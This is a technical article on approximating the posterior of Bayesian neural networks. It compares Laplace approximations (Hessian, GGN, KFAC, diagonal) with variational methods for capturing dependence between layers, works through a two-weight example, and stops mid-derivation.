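# Laplace and global inducing point approximations to the posterior of a Bayesian neural network: which capture dependence between layers

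## The posterior of a neural network and why its layers depend on one another

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single fixed value for each. Ordinary training finds one setting of the weights that fits the data, and the resulting network is often more confident than its accuracy justifies. The Bayesian approach averages the predictions of every setting, each counted in proportion to its probability given the data. Where plausible settings give different predictions, the average spreads out, and the spread measures what the network has not learned. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, trace the approach to work by David MacKay in 1992 and Radford Neal in 1995.

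Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners approximate it with a simpler distribution. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian (a normal distribution) around one trained solution. Variational inference searches a family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. The plausible values of one layer's weights depend on the values of another layer's weights. Some approximations keep this dependence, and others discard it to save computation.

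### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A feedforward network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and every layer except the last then applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number. The most common is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The layers before the last are called hidden layers. Each number a hidden layer outputs is the activation of one hidden unit, and the number of units is the layer's width. Let w be the weights of all the layers and D the training data.

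The prior p(w) is a distribution over the weights that the modeller fixes before looking at the data, usually an independent Gaussian with mean zero for each weight. The likelihood p(D|w) is the probability of the observed outputs if the weights are w. For regression with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, its logarithm is minus the sum of squared errors divided by 2σ², plus a constant. Bayes' rule combines the two:

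p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior. The denominator, called the marginal likelihood or evidence, is the probability of the data averaged over the prior, p(D) = ∫ p(D|w) p(w) dw. It does not depend on w, so it does not affect the posterior's shape, but it is useful for comparing models. Ober (2022) explains in *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* that the evidence is low both for a model too simple to fit the data and for a model whose prior covers very many functions that do not fit. Averaging over the posterior gives the predictive distribution at a new input x*, p(y*|x*, D) = ∫ p(y*|x*, w) p(w|D) dw.

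To judge an approximation q(w), one needs a measure of its distance from the posterior. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q ‖ p(w|D)) = ∫ q(w) log [ q(w) / p(w|D) ] dw,

which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. In this direction the penalty is severe when q puts probability where the posterior has almost none, and mild when q misses a region that the posterior covers.

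The formula contains the unknown posterior, so nobody can evaluate it directly. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, set out the rearrangement that gets round the problem:

log p(D) − KL(q ‖ p(w|D)) = E_q[log p(D|w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w))

Here E_q is an average over weights drawn from q. The right-hand side is computable and is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). It equals the average fit to the data minus the KL divergence of q from the prior. The ELBO can never exceed log p(D), because a KL divergence is never negative. Since log p(D) is fixed for a given model, raising the ELBO lowers the KL divergence of q from the posterior by the same amount.

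### The case with a formula

Bayesian linear regression is the standard example in which all of these objects have closed forms. The model is y = wᵀφ(x) + noise, where φ(x) is a fixed list of features of the input. Take a prior with variance α² on each weight and noise variance σ², stack the features of the N training inputs into a matrix Φ, and the posterior is exactly Gaussian with

covariance Σ = (I/α² + ΦᵀΦ/σ²)⁻¹ and mean m = ΣΦᵀy/σ².

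The posterior's precision, the inverse of its covariance, is the prior's precision plus a term that grows with the data. The evidence is also Gaussian, with y having mean zero and covariance α²ΦΦᵀ + σ²I. These results hold because the log prior and log likelihood are both quadratic in w. Their sum is therefore quadratic too, and the exponential of a downward quadratic is a Gaussian.

As Ober points out, the last layer of a neural network is a linear regression on features that the earlier layers compute. If the earlier layers are fixed and the noise is Gaussian, the last layer's weights have exactly the posterior above, with these features as Φ. Changing the earlier layers changes Φ, and therefore the mean and covariance of the last layer's weights.

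### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

The formula fails for the whole network because weights in successive layers multiply one another. With two layers and no activation function, the squared error is already a polynomial of degree four in the weights, so its exponential is not Gaussian. ReLU complicates matters further by dividing the weight space into regions with a different polynomial in each. The evidence integral then has no closed form. Numerical integration on a grid is also impractical, because with ten values per weight, even a very small network of 392 weights needs 10³⁹² evaluations. Gillis and Trappenberg (July 2026) still describe the posterior as intractable for all but the simplest networks.

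Markov chain Monte Carlo methods can still draw samples from the posterior, though this takes a lot of computation. They generate a sequence of weight settings whose long-run distribution is the posterior. They need only the product p(D|w)p(w), so they do not require the evidence p(D). Researchers use one variant, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), as the reference for neural networks. HMC treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a surface shaped by the posterior density, gives the particle a random push, follows its motion using gradients, and then accepts or rejects the end point to correct for numerical error.

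Each step of that motion needs a gradient over the entire training set. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran HMC on a 20-layer image classifier with 512 of Google's TPU processors, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the data. They checked whether separate chains agreed, using a statistic that compares the variance between chains with the variance within each one. About 91% of the predicted probabilities met the usual threshold on the CIFAR-10 image test set, and 98% did on a film-review task. The chains agreed less well on the weights. Most weights showed no sign of trouble, but enough had very large values of the statistic to make it clear that the chains were sampling different regions of weight space. HMC is therefore a better reference for predictions than for weights, which is a problem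 when studying dependence between weights.

Sampling runs for small networks have since become much larger. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026) drew 10 million samples from 10,000 independent chains for a network with four hidden layers. In their experiments, predictive quality levelled off after roughly 10 to 20 chains, so prediction alone requires far fewer samples.

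### Where the dependence comes from

The likelihood depends on the weights only through the function the whole network computes. If a change in one layer alters that function and a change in another layer restores it, the likelihood stays the same.

In a ReLU network, one can multiply all the weights and the bias going into a hidden unit by any α > 0 and divide all the weights coming out of it by α without changing the network's function, because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z). *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) uses the smallest case, c·ReLU(ax), where the pair (a, c) can become (αa, c/α). Every hidden unit has its own free scale, so a network with 1,000 hidden units has a 1,000-dimensional family of weight settings for each function. Within such a family, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias means halving its outgoing weights.

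The likelihood is constant along the family but a Gaussian prior is not, because it depends on the sum of squared weights. For a single pair with a fixed product, Kobialka and colleagues note that (w1² + w2²)/2 ≥ |w1·w2|, with equality only when |w1| = |w2|. The posterior density is therefore highest where the incoming and outgoing weights balance, and it falls on both sides. Ober describes this as an infinite mixture of modes, one per scaling. "Ridge" is perhaps the better word under a Gaussian prior, since Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, proved that exactly one scaling has the smallest sum of squares. Their small image classifiers, trained with weight decay (the penalty on squared weights that corresponds to a Gaussian prior), never reached the balanced point. This is a concern for any method that starts from a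 trained solution, because the curvature of the likelihood varies along the ridge.

Permutation is the other exact symmetry. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged. A layer of width n has n! orderings, and the counts for successive layers multiply. One hidden layer of 50 units gives about 3 × 10⁶⁴ equivalent settings, and two such layers give about 9 × 10¹²⁸. The usual prior gives all of them the same density, so the posterior contains that many exact copies of each mode. Permutation makes the layers depend on one another as strongly as rescaling does, because first-layer weights in one ordering work only with second-layer weights in the same ordering.

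The copies are redundant for prediction. *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) reports a theoretical result from 2023 that samples from a small selection of modes are enough for the exact predictive distribution. An approximation that perfectly matches one of N equivalent, well-separated modes and ignores the rest predicts correctly, even though its KL divergence from the posterior is log N. For N = 50!, this is about 148 nats (units of natural logarithm).

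A single Gaussian can predict poorly when the copies are close together but still distinct. In Ober's example, y = |w|x + noise, the posterior over w has peaks at +c and −c, each with standard deviation 0.5. The best Gaussian gives nearly exact predictions at c = 0.4, where the peaks merge, and at c = 1.5, where it covers only one of them. At c = 1.2 it covers both and puts much of its probability in the gap between them. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) shows that approximations for Bayesian neural networks can interpolate between permuted modes in the same way, which worsens their predictions. Its theoretical analysis suggests that the problem grows with network width.

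Besides exact symmetries, redundant hidden units make the layers depend on one another. When a network has more hidden units than it needs, some have nearly proportional activations on the training data, so one can replace part of another's contribution to the output. Kobialka and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer and found this redundancy in nearly every posterior sample from the larger ones.

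### The two-weight network

The smallest network with two layers has one weight in each: f(x) = w2·w1·x. Give both weights independent standard normal priors, and suppose there is one observation, y = 1 at x = 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The posterior density is then proportional to

exp[ −(w1² + w2²)/2 − (1 − w1·w2)²/0.02 ].

With only two weights, numerical integration is easy and gives a log evidence of about −2.00, which is an upper bound on any ELBO for this model.

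With w1 on the horizontal axis and w2 on the vertical, the posterior forms two narrow ridges along the branches of the curve w1·w2 = 1, one where both weights are positive and its mirror image where both are negative. The ridges peak at ±(0.995, 0.995) rather than ±(1, 1) because the prior shrinks the weights slightly. Each ridge gets thinner and lower away from its peak. The density at (2, ½) is about a third of its value at (1, 1), and at (3, ⅓) it is about 3% of that value. The density is practically zero at the origin, between the ridges. Kobialka and colleagues plot the same model with slightly different data and call the shape a butterfly.

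Once w1 is fixed, the model is a Bayesian linear regression with the single feature w1. The closed form above gives w2 a Gaussian distribution with mean 100·w1/(1 + 100·w1²) and variance 1/(1 + 100·w1²).

| Value of w1 | Mean of w2 given w1 | Standard deviation of w2 given w1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The centre and width of the second layer's distribution change with the first layer's weight, w1. When w1 is unknown, the standard deviation of the second layer's weight, w2, is about 1.19, which is larger than the prior's. The single observation barely constrains either weight separately, but it constrains their product tightly, to a posterior standard deviation of about 0.10.

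A correlation coefficient describes this dependence badly. Over the whole posterior, the correlation between w1 and w2 is about +0.70, because the weights always share a sign. Within either ridge it is about −0.85, because a larger weight in one layer requires a smaller one in the other. Both posterior means are zero by symmetry, so a network built from them outputs 0 at x = 1, where the data point is 1. If w1 comes from one posterior sample and w2 from another, their product has the wrong sign half the time.

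In wide networks, the covariance between any two weights can be small even when the layers are still tightly constrained. Kobialka and colleagues extend the example to M hidden units whose products w1·w2 must add up to a fixed slope β, and find that the covariance between the two weights of any one unit is β/M. At M = 100 and β = 1 that is only 0.01, but the covariances of the 100 pairs still add up to β, and the constraint is just as tight. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, they derive a faster decline, though the analysis covers only the neighbourhood of the smallest-norm solutions. When they sampled two larger networks on a real regression task, they found an intricate pattern of correlations among the weights.

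### Dependence between weights is not dependence between activations

Activations depend on one another, both within and between layers, even when all the weights are independent. In the two-weight network before any data arrive, the hidden activation is h = w1·x and the output is w2·h, so a large h makes a large output (of either sign) more likely. If we add a second output with its own independent weight, the two outputs are uncorrelated, but both tend to be large when h is large. At x = 1, the correlation between their squares is 0.25. *Dependence between Bayesian neural network units* (2021) proves a general version for hidden units, showing that uncorrelated weights make the units within a layer uncorrelated but still dependent.

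Correlated activations are not evidence that an approximation has kept the dependence between weights, because any distribution over weights produces them, including one in which the layers are independent. The same fact supports an argument that weight dependence may matter less than it seems. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, argues that a network with very simple weight distributions can express complicated distributions over predictions, and that under mild assumptions three sufficiently wide layers can express any predictive distribution. This result concerns what such a network can represent, and whether training finds those weights is an empirical question. Farquhar makes an exception for tasks such as continual learning, which carry the distribution over the weights from one dataset to the next.

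### One solution or one objective

The Laplace approximation starts from the MAP estimate, the weights with the highest posterior density, which ordinary training with weight decay looks for. It then measures how sharply the density falls off around that point and uses the Gaussian centred there with the same curvature. The shape of the posterior further away does not affect the result. In the two-weight network, the Gaussian is centred on one of the two peaks and depends only on the curvature there.

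Variational inference optimises an entire distribution, q. The ELBO is a single objective for all the layers, and it averages the fit over q, so a curved ridge in the posterior affects the result wherever q places probability. The chosen family determines what q can represent. Some families force the layers to be independent. Global inducing points, the most prominent family that links them, builds each layer's distribution from the sampled layers below it. It is called "global" because all the layers share one set of inputs.

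The word "global" in "global inducing point" does not refer to a global optimum. The ELBO of a neural network has many local maxima, and gradient ascent stops at one of them. Even the two-weight network has two equally good solutions when q is confined to one branch, each with an ELBO of at most −2.69 (the log evidence minus log 2), and the starting point determines which one gradient ascent reaches.

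In *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, Ryum and Kang (2026) trained six variational posteriors on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds at each of four network widths, with every weight independent. They then measured the test loss along straight lines between the posteriors. In the widest networks, the loss of the network at the mean weights rose much less than in the narrow ones, but the loss of the averaged Bayesian prediction still rose steeply. This does not rule out a better path, and Ryum and Kang removed most of the rise by shrinking the standard deviations between the end points. The runs had nevertheless converged to different distributions.

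Some of that difference is only a relabelling of the hidden units. *Structured Partial Stochasticity* describes 2023 experiments in which researchers reordered the hidden units of one variational posterior to match another, and could then interpolate between the two without loss of quality. Two local optima that differ only by a permutation make identical predictions, so there is no reason to prefer either. However, the ELBO of a single run is not enough to tell whether a different seed would have found a permuted copy or a better approximation.

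## How the Laplace approximation is built

The Laplace approximation builds a Gaussian distribution over a neural network's weights from one trained network. Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, trace it to a method for approximating integrals that Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in 1774. Denker and LeCun applied the idea to neural networks in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions* (1991) because they wanted an error bar on each output as well as a best guess. They expanded the training loss to second order around the trained weights, used the result to define a Gaussian over the weights, and calculated how much the outputs vary under it. Their Gaussian used only the second derivative of the loss with respect to each weight separately, so it treated all the weights as independent.

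In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, MacKay (1992) derived error bars and used the evidence to compare models. His networks were small enough that he could use the full matrix of second derivatives, including the entries that pair a weight in one layer with a weight in another.

### From trained weights to a Gaussian

Without its constant, the negative log posterior is L(w) = −log p(D|w) − log p(w). Ordinary training with weight decay already minimises this function, and the minimising weights, w*, are the MAP estimate. This is also true for classification, because the usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative log of a categorical likelihood (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, *Laplace Redux*).

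The next step is a second-order Taylor expansion around w*:

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L at w*. The expansion has no first-order term because the gradient is zero at a minimum. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L(w)), so the approximation is a Gaussian with mean w* and covariance H⁻¹. Its variance is small in directions where the loss rises steeply and large where the loss hardly rises. For Bayesian linear regression, L is quadratic, so the approximation equals the exact posterior.

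The construction needs no change to training, so it works on a network that someone else has trained. However, H must be positive definite, meaning that L curves upward in every direction. Training usually stops near a minimum rather than exactly at one, and the Hessian there can have negative eigenvalues. Inverting it would give some directions a negative variance.

Scaling is a simpler source of error. Training code usually minimises the average loss over the N examples, but the posterior depends on the sum, so inverting the Hessian of the average gives a covariance N times too large. In *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) recommend keeping the loss on one example separate from the averaging factor, because the factor differs between loss functions and is easy to forget. When the loss is an average, a prior precision of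 δ likewise corresponds to a weight-decay factor of δ/N.

### The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix

Most modern versions replace the exact Hessian with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN). Suppose the network has P weights and C outputs. Let J(x) be its Jacobian at w*, the C × P matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each weight. Applying the chain rule twice to the log likelihood of one example gives

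−∇² log p(y|f(x, w)) = J(x)ᵀ Λ J(x) − Σ_c r_c ∇²f_c(x, w)

The vector r is the derivative of the log likelihood with respect to the outputs, and Λ is minus its second derivative. For regression with Gaussian noise, r is the prediction error y − f divided by σ², and Λ is the identity matrix divided by σ². The first term contains only first derivatives of the network, while the second term contains its second derivatives, weighted by the error in each output.

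The GGN keeps the first term and drops the second. Summing over the data and adding the prior's precision S₀⁻¹ gives the precision matrix of the approximate posterior:

Σ⁻¹ = Σ_n J(x_n)ᵀ Λ_n J(x_n) + S₀⁻¹

This matrix always has an inverse. For any direction v in weight space, vᵀJᵀΛJv = (Jv)ᵀΛ(Jv), where Jv is the first-order change in the outputs when the weights move along v. This is non-negative if Λ is positive semi-definite, and *Efficient Subsampled Gauss-Newton and Natural Gradient Methods for Training Neural Networks* (2019) notes that Λ is positive semi-definite for squared error and cross-entropy, even though the loss is not convex in the weights. A sum of such terms is also non-negative, and the Gaussian prior adds a strictly positive amount in every direction.

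There are two common justifications for dropping the second term. It vanishes if every residual is zero, and it vanishes if the network is linear in its weights. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, reject the first as unrealistic, and undesirable too, since a perfect fit to noisy data indicates overfitting. They adopt the second, which means treating the GGN as a change of model. The original network gives way to its linearisation at w*:

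f_lin(x, w) = f(x, w*) + J(x)(w − w*)

The GGN is the exact likelihood curvature of this linearised model at w*.

For ReLU networks, the term that the GGN drops from the Hessian affects only the blocks between layers. If all the other layers are fixed, the output is piecewise linear in one layer's weights, so its second derivatives with respect to those weights are zero and the GGN matches the exact Hessian within that layer. Weights in successive layers multiply one another, so the second derivatives between layers can be nonzero. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) remarks that the Hessian and the GGN coincide for ReLU networks wherever the Hessian exists, but this is correct only within a layer.

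### The blocks between layers

The full GGN does contain cross-layer terms. Split the columns of the Jacobian by layer, so that J_i(x) holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights of layer i. The block of the precision matrix that links layers i and j is

G_ij = Σ_n J_i(x_n)ᵀ Λ_n J_j(x_n), for i ≠ j

An independent prior adds nothing to this block. Consider a network with one hidden ReLU layer and one output, f(x) = Σ_k v_k ReLU(u_k·x). The derivative of f with respect to the output weight v_l is the activation h_l(x) = ReLU(u_l·x). The derivative with respect to the incoming weights u_k is v_k x when unit k is active and zero otherwise. The entries that link u_k to v_l are therefore v_k x_n h_l(x_n)/σ² summed over the training examples on which unit k is active. These entries are generally not zero if units k and l are active on some of the same examples.

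The cross-layer blocks let the Gaussian follow the rescaling symmetry. Increasing a unit's incoming weights by a small percentage and decreasing its outgoing weights by the same percentage leaves every output unchanged to first order, so Jv = 0 for that direction v. The within-layer blocks contribute positive curvature along v, and the cross-layer blocks cancel it with equal negative curvature. Only the prior's precision remains, so the variance along v equals the prior variance. The same holds for any other direction that leaves the training outputs unchanged to first order. N training examples with C outputs each can constrain at most NC directions, so a network with more than NC weights always has such directions.

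A Gaussian can express only one form of dependence. If A is the precision matrix of a two-layer network and m the mean, then under the approximation the second layer's weights given the first layer's have

mean m₂ − A₂₂⁻¹A₂₁(w₁ − m₁) and covariance A₂₂⁻¹.

The centre of the second layer's distribution moves in a straight line as the first layer changes, while the width stays the same.

The full matrix is hard to use because of its size. With a million weights it has 10¹² entries, which take up about four terabytes in single precision, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights. Larger networks need a substitute that takes less memory and computation, such as a diagonal matrix, a low-rank matrix or KFAC, which keeps one compact block per layer.

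### The full calculation for the two-weight network

For f(x) = w2·w1·x with the single observation y = 1 at x = 1, the function to minimise is

L(w1, w2) = (w1² + w2²)/2 + 50(1 − w1·w2)².

Setting the gradient to zero gives w1 = 100(1 − w1·w2)w2 and the same equation with the weights swapped. Besides the origin, which is a saddle point, the solutions are w1 = w2 = ±√0.99, or about ±0.995. Training reaches one of these two, in this case the positive one.

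The second derivative with respect to w1 is 1 + 100·w2² = 100, and by symmetry so is the one with respect to w2. The mixed derivative is 100·w1·w2 − 100(1 − w1·w2) = 99 − 1 = 98. The Jacobian is (w2, w1) = (0.995, 0.995), so every entry of JᵀΛJ is 99, and adding the prior raises the diagonal to 100. Even though the network has no activation function, the between-layer entry is 98 in the Hessian and 99 in the GGN, because the GGN drops the residual term.

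| | Exact Hessian | GGN | Positive ridge of the true posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision matrix | [[100, 98], [98, 100]] | [[100, 99], [99, 100]] | not Gaussian |
| Correlation between w1 and w2 | −0.98 | −0.99 | about −0.85 |
| Standard deviation of each weight | 0.50 | 0.71 | about 0.48 |

A change of about 1% in one entry has a large effect here because the matrix is close to singular. The eigenvalue across the ridge is 198 for the Hessian and 199 for the GGN. Along the ridge, where one weight grows as the other shrinks, it is 2 for the Hessian and 1 for the GGN. Dropping the residual term therefore halves the precision along the ridge, leaving only the prior's contribution of 1. This doubles the variance in that direction, although the network's prediction at w* is off by only 0.01.

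Both versions capture dependence between the layers. Under the GGN, w2 given w1 has mean 0.995 − 0.99(w1 − 0.995) and standard deviation 0.10. At w1 = 1.1 the mean is 0.89, close to the exact value of 0.90. At w1 = 2 it is 0.00, while the exact value is 0.50, because the Gaussian's conditional mean follows a straight line and the ridge curves away from it.

### Two ways to predict

There are two ways to get a predictive distribution from the Gaussian over the weights. Sampled Laplace draws weight settings from the Gaussian, runs the original network with each and averages the predictions. Linearised Laplace replaces the network with f_lin. A linear function of a Gaussian variable is Gaussian, so the output at a new input x has mean f(x, w*) and covariance J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ, and no sampling is needed. For regression, one adds the noise variance σ². Classification still requires averaging the softmax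 function, which converts outputs to probabilities, but over C outputs instead of P weights. The error-bar formula that Denker and LeCun derived in 1991 is the linearised variance with a diagonal Hessian.

Immer, Korzepa and Bauer argue that predictions should be linearised when the posterior is built from the GGN. The GGN replaces the network with a linear model, and the resulting Gaussian describes plausible weights for that model. Putting those weights into the original network mixes the posterior of one model with the predictions of another. Other researchers had found in 2019 that linearised predictions worked well in regression. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer offered this explanation in 2020 and extended the method to classification.

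The two methods give very different predictions for the two-weight network. At x = 1, the linearised output has mean 0.99 and variance 1.98/199, or about 0.010. Its standard deviation of 0.10 matches that of the product w1·w2 under the true posterior. Sampling the weights from the same Gaussian and multiplying them gives a mean of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Along the Gaussian's long axis, one weight rises by t while the other falls by t. Their product is (0.995 + t)(0.995 − t) = 0.99 − t², so it moves away from the data whether t is positive or negative. The linearised model has no t² term, so every value of t fits the data equally well.

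The choice of curvature matrix explains only part of this gap. With the exact Hessian, sampled prediction gives a mean of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.37, which is better but still far from the true posterior. The posterior follows a curved ridge and a Gaussian cannot bend, so it puts probability on weights that do not fit the data, whichever curvature matrix is used. Linearised prediction works here because it replaces the network with a model that is linear in the weights, which is consistent with the Gaussian approximation.

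The difference can also be large in practice. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer applied linearised prediction and sampling to the same KFAC posterior for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Linearised prediction reached 81.4% accuracy, while sampling severely underfit and reached 21.7%. The trained network alone reached 80.9%.

Linearised prediction needs the Jacobian at every test input, which takes a lot of computation when there are many outputs, and every prediction is an extrapolation from one solution. Rodemann and colleagues still describe sampling as the usual practice in 2026. If only the last layer's weights are random, the output is linear in those weights, so the Hessian equals the GGN and sampled and linearised predictions agree. However, such a posterior cannot capture any dependence between layers.

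The linearised model also has a second form that avoids the P × P matrix. Under a Gaussian prior with covariance S₀, it is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The covariance between its outputs at two inputs is

k(x, x′) = J(x) S₀ J(x′)ᵀ.

With an independent prior, the kernel k is a sum of one contribution per layer, with no term linking the layers. Conditioning the process on data introduces the dependence between them. For one output and Gaussian noise, the variance of the output at a new input x is k(x, x) − k_xN (K_NN + σ²I)⁻¹ k_Nx, where K_NN holds the covariances between the training inputs and k_xN those between x and the training inputs. In the two-weight network, k(1, 1) = 1.98, so the variance is again 1.98 − 1.98²/1.99 ≈ 0.010. The largest matrix to invert now has one row per training example, and the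 result is exactly that of the full GGN, including its cross-layer blocks.

If training stopped short of the minimum, w* is not quite the mode of the linearised model either. That model's objective is convex, so finding its true mode is comparatively easy. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer did so on eight small classification datasets, fitting a new Gaussian to the linearised model by variational inference. The test loss (negative log likelihood) fell from 0.250 to 0.150 on a digits dataset but rose from 0.86 to 0.98 on a dataset of glass types.

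### Estimating the evidence and choosing the prior

The same quadratic expansion yields an estimate of the marginal likelihood. Replacing L with its expansion turns the evidence integral into a Gaussian integral, which has a closed form:

log p(D) ≈ log p(D|w*) + log p(w*) + (P/2) log 2π − ½ log det H

The first term is higher when w* fits the data better. The others measure how much of the prior's probability lies in the region of weights that fit about as well as w*. A sharp peak has a large determinant, which lowers the estimate for a model that fits only with finely tuned weights. In practice, the GGN again replaces H.

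For the two-weight network, the formula estimates the log evidence as −2.60 with the exact Hessian and −2.26 with the GGN. The true value is −2.00, or −2.69 counting only the ridge that the Gaussian covers. Both estimates exceed the single-ridge value. Unlike the ELBO, the Laplace estimate is not guaranteed to be a lower bound, and here the GGN inflates it by widening the Gaussian along the ridge.

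The main use of the estimate is to choose the prior precision δ. This choice strongly affects the Laplace approximation, because the prior alone sets the width of the GGN posterior in every direction where the data add no curvature. If both weights in the small network have prior precision δ, the Laplace estimate peaks at δ ≈ 0.5 with either matrix, while the exact evidence peaks at about 0.6. The approximation therefore selects a reasonable prior even though its value for the evidence is off by a few tenths.

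MacKay proposed retraining the network after each update of the prior, which is too slow for large models. In *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021) instead update the prior during training. They train for one or more epochs (passes through the data), estimate the marginal likelihood at the current weights, take several gradient steps on the prior precision of each layer, and resume training. The formula assumes that the weights are a MAP estimate, which they are not during training, so the procedure relies on the marginal likelihood estimate being useful before the weights get there. On a one-dimensional regression problem, using a network with 5,221 weights, which was small enough to compute the full GGN, runs from three very different starting values of δ all reached the optimum found by grid search.

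The determinant is difficult to compute for larger problems. When there are few training examples, a matrix identity replaces the P × P determinant with an NC × NC one and keeps every cross-layer block. Otherwise, the researchers used KFAC or a diagonal approximation. With KFAC, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80.5% for a convolutional network and 86.1% for a residual network, compared with 77.4% and 83.7% for baselines that mostly used cross-validation to set the prior. Training took about twice as long as a single ordinary run.

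The method matched or beat cross-validated Bayesian predictions on six of eight small regression datasets, using only the trained network's own output. However, a more complete curvature matrix does not guarantee a better choice of prior. On the yacht dataset, where the method did worst, the full GGN was the least reliable version, with a test loss of 5.89, compared with 1.48 for KFAC and 1.01 for a cross-validated Laplace approximation.

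Comparing architectures seems to require even less detail. Immer, Bauer and colleagues ranked about 40 networks each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using a diagonal approximation, which ignores all dependence between weights, and the rank correlation with test accuracy was 97% on both. It was 69% on the Fashion-MNIST clothing images, probably because the method often ranked a much smaller network above a slightly more accurate one. MacKay had dismissed diagonal approximations as "no good" in 1992. They worked well for ranking models, but Immer, Bauer and colleagues note that diagonal Laplace posteriors often predict much worse than those with more structure.

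## Which versions of the Laplace approximation keep the links between layers

The full covariance matrix of a modern network is too large to store, so people keep only part of it, compress it, or compute with it without ever forming it. The most popular shortcuts drop the blocks that link the layers. Under linearised prediction, the mean output does not depend on the covariance, so the choice of shortcut affects only the error bars and, in classification, the confidence.

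### Diagonal and Kronecker-factored matrices

The version that needs the least computation and memory stores only the diagonal of the precision matrix, one number per weight, and sets every other entry to zero. Inverting the matrix then takes one reciprocal per weight. This approximation drops all correlations between weights, both within and between layers.

KFAC keeps correlation within each layer. Li, Klasson and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, attribute the factorisation to James Martens and Roger Grosse (2015) and its popularity in Laplace approximations to Ritter and colleagues (2018). KFAC relies on the form of a layer's gradient. Let a be the m activations entering a layer with weight matrix W, and let s = Wa be the n numbers the layer computes before its nonlinear function. Backpropagation supplies g, the derivative of the log likelihood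 with respect to s. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to W_ij is g_i·a_j. Written as a vector, the layer's gradient is a ⊗ g, where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of a by every entry of g.

For the usual likelihoods, the GGN equals the expected outer product of this gradient with itself, with labels drawn from the network's own predictions. The block for layer l is therefore

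G_l = Σ_n E[ (a_n a_nᵀ) ⊗ (g_n g_nᵀ) ],

which is still exact. KFAC then replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

G_l ≈ N · A ⊗ B, where A is the average of a aᵀ and B is the average of g gᵀ.

The Kronecker product of A and B equals the exact block if there is only one training example, or if the entries of a aᵀ are uncorrelated with those of g gᵀ across the data. The factors A and B have m² + n² entries, compared with (mn)² for the exact block. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that is two million entries instead of 10¹².

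The same algebra applied to two different layers, i and j, gives the cross-layer block Σ_n E[(a_i a_jᵀ) ⊗ (g_i g_jᵀ)], so these blocks can in principle be factored. Martens and Grosse included a variant that connects neighbouring layers. Standard Laplace implementations set all of these blocks to zero.

Adding the prior causes a smaller problem, because A ⊗ B + δI is no longer a Kronecker product. An eigendecomposition of the two factors solves this exactly. If α and β are eigenvalues of the factors (with N absorbed into one of them), the variance in the corresponding direction is 1/(αβ + δ). A common shortcut adds √δI to each factor, which gives a variance of 1/((α + √δ)(β + √δ)). Li and colleagues use this shortcut to keep the covariance in Kronecker form. It can be very inaccurate in directions that the data contain no information about. With α = 0, β = 100 and δ = 1, the exact variance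 is 1, the same as the prior's, but the shortcut gives about 0.01.

### What the missing blocks cost

The two-weight network has one weight per layer, so the diagonal version, KFAC and exact layer blocks all replace the GGN precision matrix [[100, 99], [99, 100]] with [[100, 0], [0, 100]]. This reduces the variance of each weight from 100/199, or about 0.50, to 0.01, which is the variance w1 would have if w2 were known exactly. Since w2 is not known, w1 can vary widely as long as w2 moves in the opposite direction.

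The weights now look fifty times more certain, yet the prediction becomes less certain. Both derivatives of the output are 0.995 at the MAP estimate, so the linearised predictive variance at x = 1 is 0.99 times the sum of the two variances and twice the covariance. With the full matrix this is

0.99 × (100 + 100 − 2·99)/199 ≈ 0.010,

and without the cross-layer entry it is 0.99 × (0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 0.020. The negative covariance had cancelled almost all of the two large variances.

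Depth makes the effect worse. Take a chain of L weights, f(x) = w_L···w2·w1·x, with the same single observation and the same priors. At the balanced MAP estimate every weight is close to 1, so every derivative is close to 1 and every diagonal entry of the precision matrix is close to 101. The predictive variance is then approximately

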